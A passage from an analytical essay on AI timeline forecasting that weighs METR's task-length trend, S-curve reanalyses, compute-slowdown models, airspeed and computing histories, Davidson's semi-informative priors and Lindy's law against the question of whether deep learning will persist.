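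| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

Kwa and colleagues found that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They also thought growth might have sped up in 2024, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible shorter doubling time at four months. The Information's report gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

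METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR can only bracket a model's ability if the model fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it could only say "at least 16 hours", and it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its task suite couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

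In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that used much longer tasks and also tested judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, the exponential trend continued on tasks a program can check. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

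### How far to trust the points

METR assumes, in fitting its logistic curve, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption in October 2026 and fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. On their curve, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises almost as METR assumes outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold jumps. Their curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's on all twelve measures they used, and most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models.

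They don't challenge the exponential growth. Their rescaled estimates of the models' underlying ability matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. So the chart may really be tracking ability, with human time as an approximate label.

That matters for extrapolation because difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than about a day. If it barely rises between a week and a month, AI systems will be able to do month-long tasks soon after week-long ones. If it rises steeply, reaching month-long tasks could take years longer, even if underlying progress continues at the same pace.

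Another reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), looks at errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could be wrong too if METR's strongest engineers did the hardest tasks, a bias the reanalysis did not test.

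### Extending the line to a month

Kwa and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, so the horizon would have to grow 91-fold, or double 6.5 times, to reach a month. This would take 46 months if the horizon doubled every seven months, putting the date in early 2029, or 26 months if it doubled every four, putting the date in June 2027.

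For September 2026, the slower trend line gives a task length of 9.5 hours and the faster one gives 33. GPT-6 Astra's reported task length, one working week, is close to the faster line. If task length doubles only every seven months from Astra onward, it still reaches a working month by late 2027.

A month-long horizon, however, means succeeding half the time on self-contained software tasks that a program can grade, which isn't transformative AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on real research work inside the company rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to these four numbers gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and just over two hours in October. Two hours is a small fraction of a working week, but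 the increase implies a doubling time of about five months, which isn't much slower than METR's.

Ramez Naam is more pessimistic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that the gap between real work and the forecasts is widening, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The four published numbers are too few to establish the growth rate, but they make it hard to defend a forecast that treats METR's horizon as the length of a real job an AI can do unsupervised.

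### Is extending the line neutral too?

Task length could be measured for any system, but every model in the table is an LLM, so the slope shows how fast developers have improved LLMs. It is unclear whether the trend would still predict the date of transformative AI if something other than deep learning produced it.

Whether a forecast based on METR's trend is evidence that deep learning will persist depends on why the forecaster expects the trend to continue. One reason might be that LLMs will keep improving as they have. This is a stronger assumption than that deep learning won't stall, so a forecast that relies on it can't be evidence that deep learning will persist.

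Another reason to expect the trend to continue might be that AI researchers will keep finding ways to sustain it, whatever methods they use. A forecast based on this reason is nearly or entirely neutral about methods. But it also makes early arrival about as likely without deep learning as with it, so it gives almost no support to claim (b), the argument from short timelines to persistence.

Most people who extend METR's line don't say which of these they mean. The line's history gives some support to the second, because developers have already changed their methods once and the line stayed straight.

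### Two S-curves under a straight line

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani offered a different account of METR's data. They first fitted a single S-curve, which starts out exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling, to the 15 leading models METR had measured up to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had tried S-curves and found that the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues' fit put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

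The difference comes partly from how the two analyses measure error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 25% error counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised squared error in the horizon itself, so missing GPT-5's three hours by 20 minutes counts 400 times as much as missing GPT-4's four minutes by one minute, even though the GPT-4 error is proportionally larger. The last few models therefore largely determine their curve. Its squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's line, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

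Their more interesting proposal separates the base model from reasoning training:

horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

The base and reasoning components each follow an S-curve over time, and the reasoning component is zero for models without reasoning. The fitted base curve has its inflection point at 21 November 2024, just after the first reasoning model came out, and the fitted reasoning curve has its inflection point at 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's line until about July 2026 and then levels off.

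The paper also proves a general result about multiplying S-curves whose inflections are evenly spaced. Each component grows exponentially before its inflection and hardly at all some time after it. With three equal components, the growth rate of the product falls to two thirds of its original value when the first one flattens, then to one third, then to zero. Keeping the line straight requires a new component each time an old one flattens. On this view, extending METR's line means predicting more breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning.

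The base curve rests on little data, because hardly any of the 15 models released after o1-preview lacked reasoning training. Still, models without this training have also improved much more slowly on Epoch AI's index. It's reasonable to conclude that the trend line would have bent downward by now if developers had only kept improving the 2023 recipe.

A continuing trend is therefore weak evidence that the same method is still producing it. Reasoning training happened to be an addition to LLMs, so both deep learning and the transformer persisted through the change. But the chart would look the same if the next advance came from outside deep learning, just as airspeed records kept rising when jets replaced propellers.

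### What happened to the prediction

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Since o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes seven weeks before the inflection date, the single curve must level off at roughly four hours. GPT-5.2, which wasn't in the data, already had a horizon of six hours, and the entire confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was above four hours. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper first in its "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" because the next model after the analysis didn't fit the predicted curve.

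The base-and-reasoning version should be judged separately because it allowed growth for longer. METR's trend, which doubles every seven months, gives a time horizon of about eight hours in July 2026, when the two forecasts diverge. By then, reasoning would be at about half its ceiling and the base curve well past its inflection, so the horizon could roughly double again, to about 16 hours.

| Forecast | Horizon in September 2026 |
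|---|---|
| Single S-curve | about 4 hours |
| Seven-month doubling from o3 | 9.5 hours |
| Base and reasoning S-curves | at most about 16 hours |
| Four-month doubling from o3 | 33 hours |
| Reported for GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours |

These are rough reconstructions, and METR measured the last value on a different set of tasks. Even so, both S-curves look far too low, and so does the seven-month line that was METR's main result. The faster, four-month rate, which METR had mentioned as a possibility, fits best. A forecaster who could have claimed success with either rate deserves less credit than one who had committed in advance to the four-month rate.

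Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, and they asked people to check later which curves had done better. They did not claim that a plateau was certain. Their central claim, that growth stops when breakthroughs stop, could still be right even if their dates were wrong, since reasoning may have a much higher ceiling than their fit allowed, or another breakthrough may have arrived since.

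### What the new points are evidence for

When models released in 2026 fall on a trend line that a forecaster drew in 2025, their results are new evidence, even if the forecaster assumed that deep learning would persist, but the line's projection beyond 2026 is not yet evidence.

The new points are strong evidence against a plateau in 2025 or early 2026. They are also evidence that the faster growth wasn't a brief surge, at least on tasks a program can check.

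The new points are weaker evidence about persistence, because we would expect the same points in most scenarios where deep learning fails. Suppose someone in early 2026 gave persistence a probability of 0.6, a stall by the end of the year 0.1, and a later stall or a successful rival 0.3. The new points count only against the early stall. Even if they rule it out, the probability of persistence rises only to 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67.

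If task lengths stay on the trend line for another year, that would rule out a stall in that year and raise the figure again. People can reasonably, if slowly, become confident this way that deep learning will persist, provided they haven't already counted the same models' benchmark scores as evidence.

### What if compute slows down?

The line might also bend because developers run short of compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive how much that would matter. They assume that a model's horizon depends on the effective compute used to train it. They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute, and that ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After a short adjustment period,

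growth of horizon = g × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Here g is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute, and r is how fast algorithms improve relative to the compute spent on experiments. "Compute" means all the compute used for research and training.

Both horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that g was constant. If g stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months.

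They checked whether g is constant using two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in compute but share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the relationship was close to a straight line with a common slope (R² = 0.91, or 0.95 after correcting for models trained on more or less data than is efficient). It flattened somewhat at the top, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

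They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, a month-long horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they require falls in the slow period. For example, if growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year after that would slip by one year, and one due three years after would slip by three. If g declines, as the small flattening suggests, the delays get longer. Even a week-long horizon would then come seven years late instead of two.

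GPT-6 Astra has apparently already reached that week-long horizon, before the slowdown was due to begin. This suggests that compute isn't the only thing driving the trend, though it doesn't refute the model. The largest known training runs grew no faster in 2025 and 2026 than before, while the horizon doubled nearly twice as fast as in the data used for the model.

Their model also leaves out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without needing more compute. METR has since looked for signs that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Its best estimate, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's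 use of its own AI in research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this properly. If the estimate is even roughly right, a compute slowdown would delay AI's ability to do long tasks by less than Whitfill and colleagues calculate.

The forecast is conditional on deep learning persisting, because its value of g comes from LLMs. A slowdown would lower P(S|D), the probability of early arrival if deep learning persists, and give rival methods more time. If P(S|D) fell from 0.5 to 0.3 and the chance of early arrival by another route stayed at 0.1, the probability of persistence given early arrival would fall from 0.88 to 0.82. A seven-year delay would do more to weaken the argument that a new method has no time to catch up.

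### The AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, builds on METR's trend more explicitly than anyone else. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the group has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The group's forecasts first extend the trend to an automated coder, a system that could take over a programmer's work but isn't yet transformative AI. They then estimate how much such a system would speed up AI research.

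Naam says influential forecasts predict that by 2027 AI will do tasks that take people years. A working year is about 2,000 hours, 50 times GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon. At a constant 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach a horizon of one working year around May 2028, so the 2027 forecasts can be right only if the doubling time keeps shrinking.

These forecasts assume that LLMs or their close descendants reach the automated coder milestone, so they assume that deep learning persists at least until then. Their assumption about later progress is harder to state, because AI systems that speed up research might improve deep learning or discover its replacement. If they discover a replacement, transformative AI could arrive very early, built with a method that nobody had heard of when the forecast was made.

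METR's November results give some reason to expect AI assistance to help the existing paradigm more than its rivals. The models do best on work that a program can check, such as tuning a training recipe, and worst on work that takes judgment, such as choosing a new research direction. This reason to expect deep learning to persist doesn't depend on any arrival date, but it would no longer hold if the models' judgment caught up.

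## Airspeed and computing: trends that outlived their technologies

METR's trend line stayed straight when reasoning models arrived, but those models added reasoning to LLMs rather than replacing them, so we don't yet know whether the trend would continue if LLMs were replaced. In aviation and computing, performance kept improving as engineers abandoned one technology for another. These histories suggest that a forecast of a trend can be correct even if the technology behind it doesn't last.

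### The airspeed record

The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI) ratifies speed records for aircraft. These are some of the official ones.

| Date | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1920 | Nieuport-Delage 29V | Propeller | 275 |
| October 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Propeller | 709 |
| April 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Propeller | 755 |
| November 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 |
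| August 1955 | F-100C Super Sabre | Jet | 1,323 |
| March 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,822 |
| May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 3,332 |
| July 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 3,530 |

Between 1920 and 1934 the record rose by about 29.5 km/h a year. Suppose someone in 1934 had extended that line to predict when an aeroplane would reach 1,000 km/h. They would have said September 1944. The official record passed 1,000 km/h in June 1947, and by August 1955 it was 1,323 km/h, exactly where the line put it. (The exact match is luck, since other starting and ending years give a somewhat different line.)

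Propellers had little to do with this success. The speed record rose by only 46 km/h between 1934 and 1939, and even now the fastest piston-engined aircraft reach only about 855 km/h in level flight. So the forecast was good even though the technology behind its data had nearly reached its limit. Someone in 1934 who expected aircraft to reach 1,000 km/h in ten years would have been nearly right about the date, but wrong to conclude that propellers would get them there.

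The airspeed record didn't keep rising at its old rate for long after jets took over. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020) finds that it rose by an average of 16 mph (26 km/h) a year until 1955, and by 129 mph (208 km/h) a year from then until 1965. The Fairey Delta 2 alone raised the record by as much as the earlier trend would have in 19 years. Jets had already held the record for a decade, so the switch to jets doesn't explain the timing of the jump. The land speed record, however, went from rising 1.8 mph a year to 164 mph a year at about the time the first jet-propelled vehicles appeared, according to AI Impacts.

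Then the rise in airspeed stopped. FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)* gives the SR-71's speed as 3,529.56 km/h, and FAI's *Eldon Joersz* (2016) notes that the record still stood forty years later. Scott Alexander, who used the airspeed record in his Astral Codex Ten post on S-curves, says that ramjets had reached their limit and that there wasn't the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. (FAI classes the SR-71's engine as a turbojet.)

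He seems to be right about the will. The X-15, a rocket plane, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, so people could already fly twice as fast as the record. It doesn't count as a successor on the chart because a larger aircraft had to carry it into the air. Lockheed built only 32 SR-71s, and the US Air Force retired them in 1998. Lockheed Martin proposed a faster replacement in 2013, but there was no confirmed test flight by 2025.

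### The price of computation

Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) plots how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, after inflation, for 49 machines spanning the twentieth century. He counts five technologies: electromechanical calculators like those the US census used in 1890, then relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law strictly concerns the number of transistors on a chip, so it covers only the integrated circuits.

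Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they couldn't make them any smaller without losing the vacuum. Transistors then replaced them. The transistor was invented around 1947, so it already existed when the television network CBS used a vacuum-tube computer to predict the result of the 1952 presidential election.

Computing didn't improve at a constant rate either. According to Kurzweil, speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. Someone who extended the pre-1950 rate would have predicted a 40-fold improvement from 1950 to 1966, but the actual improvement was 256-fold.

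Kurzweil chose the machines himself, but other researchers have found the same acceleration. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, cite work by Nordhaus and by Nagy and colleagues that found computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods. Farmer and Lafond suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

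The acceleration doesn't seem to have lasted. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper about what might follow AGI, estimates that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, doubling roughly every 20 months. At that rate, $1,000 would have bought about 25,000 times as much computing in 2026 as in 2001. With doubling every year, it would have bought about 34 million times as much. The 1.5 is a long-run average, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too large for that to matter.

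Kurzweil also expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and another technology to replace integrated circuits, but developers still train AI on them. He made the opposite mistake from the imagined forecaster of 1934, because the technology outlasted the rate of improvement. Neither forecaster could have learned from the chart alone which would last longer.

### What studies of many technologies found

Two famous histories are a poor sample, since people remember them because the trends lasted. Farmer and Lafond tested 53 technologies. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift:

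log cost next year = log cost this year + average yearly change + random shock

They then pretended to be in the past, forecast each technology's cost from the data available at the time, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Some trends broke, but too rarely and too mildly to make forecasting useless. Costs changed at very different rates. Solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, nuclear power became two or three times more expensive, and the price of coal showed no trend over 150 years.

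Errors grow with distance in this model because the shocks add up and because the forecaster has only estimated the average change. If the yearly shocks are independent and have a typical size of K, a forecast made from m yearly changes has a typical error after t years of

K × √(t + t²/m)

METR's series covers about seven years. With m = 7, a forecast's typical error after ten years is 4.6 times its typical error after one year. The real ratio is probably larger, because Farmer and Lafond's data fit better with a model in which successive shocks tend to go in the same direction.

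Nagy and colleagues compared several forecasting rules in 2013, including Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law not far behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly better, and the two rules' errors were usually similar in size and direction.

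We should expect this if production grows exponentially, because total production then doubles at regular intervals and the two rules give the same forecast. Their forecasts differ when production slows, because Wright's law then predicts slower progress. Whitfill and colleagues similarly predict slower AI progress if growth in compute slows.

These studies make it reasonable to trust a trend without fully understanding its causes, provided the margins of error are wide. They are less helpful for predicting what happens to a trend when one technology replaces another. Farmer and Lafond measured costs instead of abilities, and their forecast errors cover all breaks in a trend without separating out the times when a new technology took over.

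### Alexander's argument that extrapolation works either way

In May 2026, Alexander used this kind of history in Astral Codex Ten to argue against people who think AGI is far away because it needs a new paradigm. Besides his Lindy estimates, he gave a three-step argument.

1. While LLMs still turn more compute into better results, laboratories won't risk switching to something else.
2. If LLMs stop improving, there will be "a few months of confusion" while the laboratories try out proposals they already have.
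3. One of the proposals will work, and progress will continue from where LLMs stopped, at the same rate.

He concludes that extrapolating from LLMs is the best way to forecast AI, whether or not they get all the way to AGI.

The claim that a successor will start where LLMs stop is the safest part of the argument, because it is nearly true by definition. A new method appears on a chart of the best results only after it beats the old one, so the chart leaves out its weak early years. But if the field has to wait for a better method, the chart shows a plateau. Farmer and Lafond model progress as a random walk, so after a stall their forecast resumes from the current level and doesn't make up the lost ground. They found that this predicts costs better than assuming a return to the old trend line. If laboratories needed five years to find a successor, later milestones would arrive about five years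 late.

We can only guess how long the wait would be. The transistor is encouraging because it was available before vacuum tubes reached their limits. The claim about the rate of progress has less support. After the changes of technology in airspeed, land speed and computing, progress was sometimes about as fast as before and sometimes much faster. But this sample is biased because it includes only successor technologies that succeeded.

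Alexander's argument is about successors to LLMs, and he thinks AGI will probably still use deep learning, because it seems a reasonable way to imitate the brain's learning on a computer. But the three steps would work equally well for a successor from outside deep learning. If they are right, someone can extend today's trend and correctly predict the date of transformative AI, but be wrong that deep learning will persist, just as a forecaster in 1934 could be right about 1,000 km/h and wrong about propellers.

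### The case against forecasting past a paradigm shift

Genewein and colleagues are much less confident. They discuss the step from AGI to superintelligence, which they define as a system that outperforms large organisations of human experts, but their reasons apply equally to the arrival of AGI. They say that only one of the four routes they describe, scaling up current methods, has past data for fitting a forecast. They call forecasts beyond a paradigm shift "quite vacuous" because it is hard to predict how much energy, compute or data a new paradigm would need.

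Not knowing the next technology doesn't ruin a forecast if the things that sustain the trend, such as money and a supply of ideas, will still be there after the change. In 1934, a forecaster who knew nothing about jet engines could still have predicted the speed of aircraft twenty years later. But a forecast of AI progress after deep learning would have to rely on an analogy with aircraft or computers, because there would be no direct evidence about the new method.

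Their practical objection is more damaging to Alexander. Researchers may not recognise a new paradigm until someone has tried it at a large scale, and scaling it up could take a lot of work and investment, using hardware and software designed for something else. His few months could then turn into years. The delay would be longest for a method that needs analog computers or chips that imitate neurons, because it would have to wait for factories.

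The two sides partly agree, since Genewein and colleagues also expect paradigm shifts to come mainly when existing methods reach their limits. They distinguish these shifts from "evolutions" of the current paradigm, such as better memory or the ability to keep learning after training, and think AGI will need some of these evolutions. Deep learning might persist even through what they call a paradigm shift, because a completely new network design trained by gradient descent would still be deep learning.

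### What each history implies for persistence

The earlier example gave deep learning a 0.6 probability of persisting, and early arrival a probability of 0.5 if it does. The histories of airspeed and computing suggest very different probabilities of early arrival if it doesn't.

| If deep learning fails | Chance of early arrival without it | Overall chance of early arrival | Persistence, if arrival is early |
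|---|---|---|---|
| A successor continues the trend, as in computing | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Either outcome is equally likely | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Almost nothing replaces it, as in airspeed after 1976 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.97 |

Extending the trend does not support claim (b), the argument from short timelines to persistence. If AI progress resembles computing, a trend-based forecast of 50% holds with or without deep learning, so it is no evidence that deep learning will persist. If AI progress resembles airspeed after 1976, early arrival would almost prove persistence, but the 50% forecast applies only if deep learning persists.

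Computing would be the better guide only if the limit that stops deep learning were specific to deep learning, rather than inherent in building intelligent machines. Buyers would have to keep paying for more capable AI without caring how it works, as they did for cheaper calculation. A promising alternative would also have to already exist and be able to use most of the existing chips, data and engineers.

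Airspeed after 1976 is the better guide if the next improvement costs more than anyone will pay, or if governments prevent it. Genewein and colleagues list both as possible bottlenecks. They think accidents or public backlash could lead to a deliberate slowdown, although competition between countries might override it. A stall would also matter only if it came early enough. The 1976 stall didn't affect forecasts of when aircraft would reach 1,000 km/h, because they had already passed that speed, and AI progress could likewise stop well above the level needed to transform the economy.

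Alexander says in the Astral Codex Ten post on S-curves that a smart engineer could have worked out the top speed of the last engines, and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next ones. Nobody can yet calculate a similar limit for AI, because nobody knows why scaling laws work or whether they will stop. Whether investors would pay for a successor to deep learning is easier to study, but today's budgets overstate their willingness, because they were set while deep learning was improving. If it stopped improving, laboratories would need money for a successor just when investors had most reason to doubt them. The laboratories would still own their chips, an advantage that the designers of a faster SR-71 lacked, but the airspeed history would deserve more weight if deep learning had failed than it seems to deserve now.

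## Forecasts that assume no particular method

Claim (b), the argument from short timelines to persistence, needs an early date for AGI that doesn't come from deep learning's progress. One way to look for one is to ignore how AI systems work and ask only how long people have been trying to build AGI. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting, which most people treat as the start of AI research. Each year this person learns how many researchers work on AI, how much compute they use, and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about neural networks or any other method.

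Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, and at no greater cost.

### Learning from years of failure

He started from Laplace's rule of succession, which Laplace applied to whether the sun will rise tomorrow. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, the model treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule initially treats every possible value of that chance as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the next trial has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. With 64 failures by 2020, the chance of success is 1/66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036.

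Davidson thought this was far too high. Before any failures the rule gives a chance of one half, so someone using it in 1956 would have expected AGI within ten years with 91% confidence. He therefore replaced the one half with a "first-trial probability", which is the chance of success in the first year given only what people know about ambitious projects in general. If it is 1/N, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is 1/(N + n), and the chance of at least one success in the next k years is

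k/(N + n − 1 + k)

(This assumes what he calls one "virtual success", a setting that controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years go by without success. With one virtual success the yearly chance falls to 1/150, with ten it falls only to 1/105, and with a tenth of one it falls to 1/600. He prefers values between a half and one.)

To choose N, he compared AGI with four groups of other achievements.

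| Comparison | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | About 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic view | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
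| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the top row, he listed eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures, his conservative estimate gives AGI only a 25% chance in its first century, which corresponds to 1/300. The third row is a check against absurd results. If scientists are trying to build ten transformative technologies and each has a high yearly chance of success, the method predicts more upheaval than anyone expects. He considered all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

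With N = 300 and 64 failures, the chance that the next 16 years also fail is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

Everything else cancels. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%. His range for N gives 1.5% to 8.9%.

The 64 failures have reduced the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, so the low estimate comes almost entirely from the first guess. For the same reason, choosing a different modern start date hardly changes the result. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, gives 4.8%, and starting in 1945 gives 4.1%. Starting in 5000 BC gives 0.22%, but that treats a year in the ancient world as equal to a modern one. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the figure rose to about 3%.

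### From 4% to 8%

Counting calendar years as trials doesn't account for how much effort goes into AI, so Davidson also counted trials in two other ways. In the first, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years researchers have spent on AI. The number of AI papers had grown by 11.4% a year for two decades, while the US research workforce had grown by 4.3% a year since 1930. Because AI research was growing unusually fast, this method counts more trials each year, which raises the estimate to 8%. In the second, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop one AI system, which gives an estimate of 15%.

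To get his headline figure of 8%, he starts with 30% of the weight on each of the three definitions and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then reduces the weight on any version that made AGI likely before 2020. Less optimistic settings give 1%, and more optimistic ones give 18%.

The compute version partly reintroduces the assumption about methods. Davidson acknowledges that it adopts the hypothesis that larger training runs drive progress towards AGI. To convert research effort into compute, he used the same measurement of image-recognition networks that Cotra relied on. He also assumed that the largest training run of 2036 might cost as much as $100 billion, and granted that this is plausible only if earlier systems pay off. If AGI comes from a new learning algorithm that needs little compute, training a larger LLM is not a step towards it. The hypothesis doesn't require deep learning, since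 other methods might also turn compute into ability. But it favours methods that resemble deep learning in that respect, and the spending forecast depends on deep learning's success.

Averaging only the calendar-year and researcher-year estimates gives about 6%. Even the count of researchers isn't entirely neutral, because many of them joined the field after deep learning started to work, but it doesn't depend on which methods they will succeed with.

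### What the years since 2021 change

After five more years without AGI, 11 trials remain until 2036, and the formula gives 11/379, or 2.9%. Almost all of the fall from 4.2% comes from the shorter window, since the chance for a full 16 years falls only from 4.22% to 4.17%. Davidson calculated in advance that his headline estimate would drop from 8% to 4.6% if nobody had built AGI by 2025.

Compute grew much faster than he expected. His central forecast had the price of compute falling a hundredfold by 2036 and the largest run costing $1 billion, which allows for about 1,000 trials after GPT-3, each a 1% increase in compute. The largest known run grew about 1,700-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4, which is roughly 750 trials. So developers went through three quarters of the trials he allowed for in about five years without producing AGI. But they will probably also go through many more by 2036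 than he allowed for, so it isn't obvious that the compute-based estimate should fall.

Davidson deliberately left out everything about what AI systems can do, so ChatGPT, the reasoning models and METR's trend don't affect his estimate. He acknowledged that some people would consider this the most important evidence. They may well be right, but nearly all of it comes from deep learning. His figure for 2036 is now about 3% to 5%, whereas Demski puts the chance of a self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at around 50%. Most of that gap must come from watching deep learning improve, or from arguments about where the improvement leads.

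### Where Lindy's law comes from

Similar reasoning can estimate how long deep learning will last. Laplace's rule gives a k/(n + 1 + k) chance of a success in the next k trials. If a success means that something ends, and the trials are days instead of years, the 1 becomes negligible and the result is the Lindy rule. Something that has lasted *a* years has this chance of lasting at least *t* more:

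*a*/(*a* + *t*)

Richard Gott derived the rule differently, from the idea that an observer probably doesn't arrive at a special moment. If today is equally likely to fall at any point in deep learning's lifespan, the fraction of the lifespan already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Deep learning lasts at least *t* more years only if that fraction is at most *a*/(*a* + *t*), which has probability *a*/(*a* + *t*). *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) gives the 95% range that Gott's rule implies for the remaining lifespan, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. For deep learning in 2026, dated from 2010, that is five months to 624 years.

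The chance of lasting is one half when *t* equals *a*, so Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, expects the transformer to last nine more years and deep learning sixteen. He also gives the transformer a 25% chance of ending within three years and deep learning the same chance within five, since the chance of lasting is 75% when *t* is about a third of *a*. He regards these times as upper bounds, because the number of AI researchers is growing so quickly and AI may soon add to it.

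Under the formula above, the average remaining life is infinite, because a few things last enormously long. The formula therefore doesn't match the common statement of the law, "on average, it will last as long again". *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which applies the law to signs of technology beyond Earth, starts instead from an average remaining life proportional to age. If that average equals the age, the chance of lasting *t* more years is the square of *a*/(*a* + *t*), and deep learning's median remaining life is 6.6 years instead of 16.

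Either version may be unreliable. *Predicting future duration from present age* argues that Gott's principle doesn't justify his predictions. An earlier article of almost the same name, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, explains the mistake. Before learning something's age, an observer may think they are equally likely to be seeing it at any point in its lifespan. Once they know the age, they have to combine it with what they already believed about how long such things last. Gott's formula is correct if they first thought a lifespan of 1 to 10 years was as likely as one of 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000 years, but most people know more than that about how long something is likely to last.

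*The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) offers a better foundation. Ord shows that older things can have longer futures even if each has a constant risk of ending, as long as nobody knows how large that risk is. Surviving long is then evidence that the risk is small. He also notes that experiments have confirmed the effect for some kinds of thing but not for others.

### The inference without the circularity

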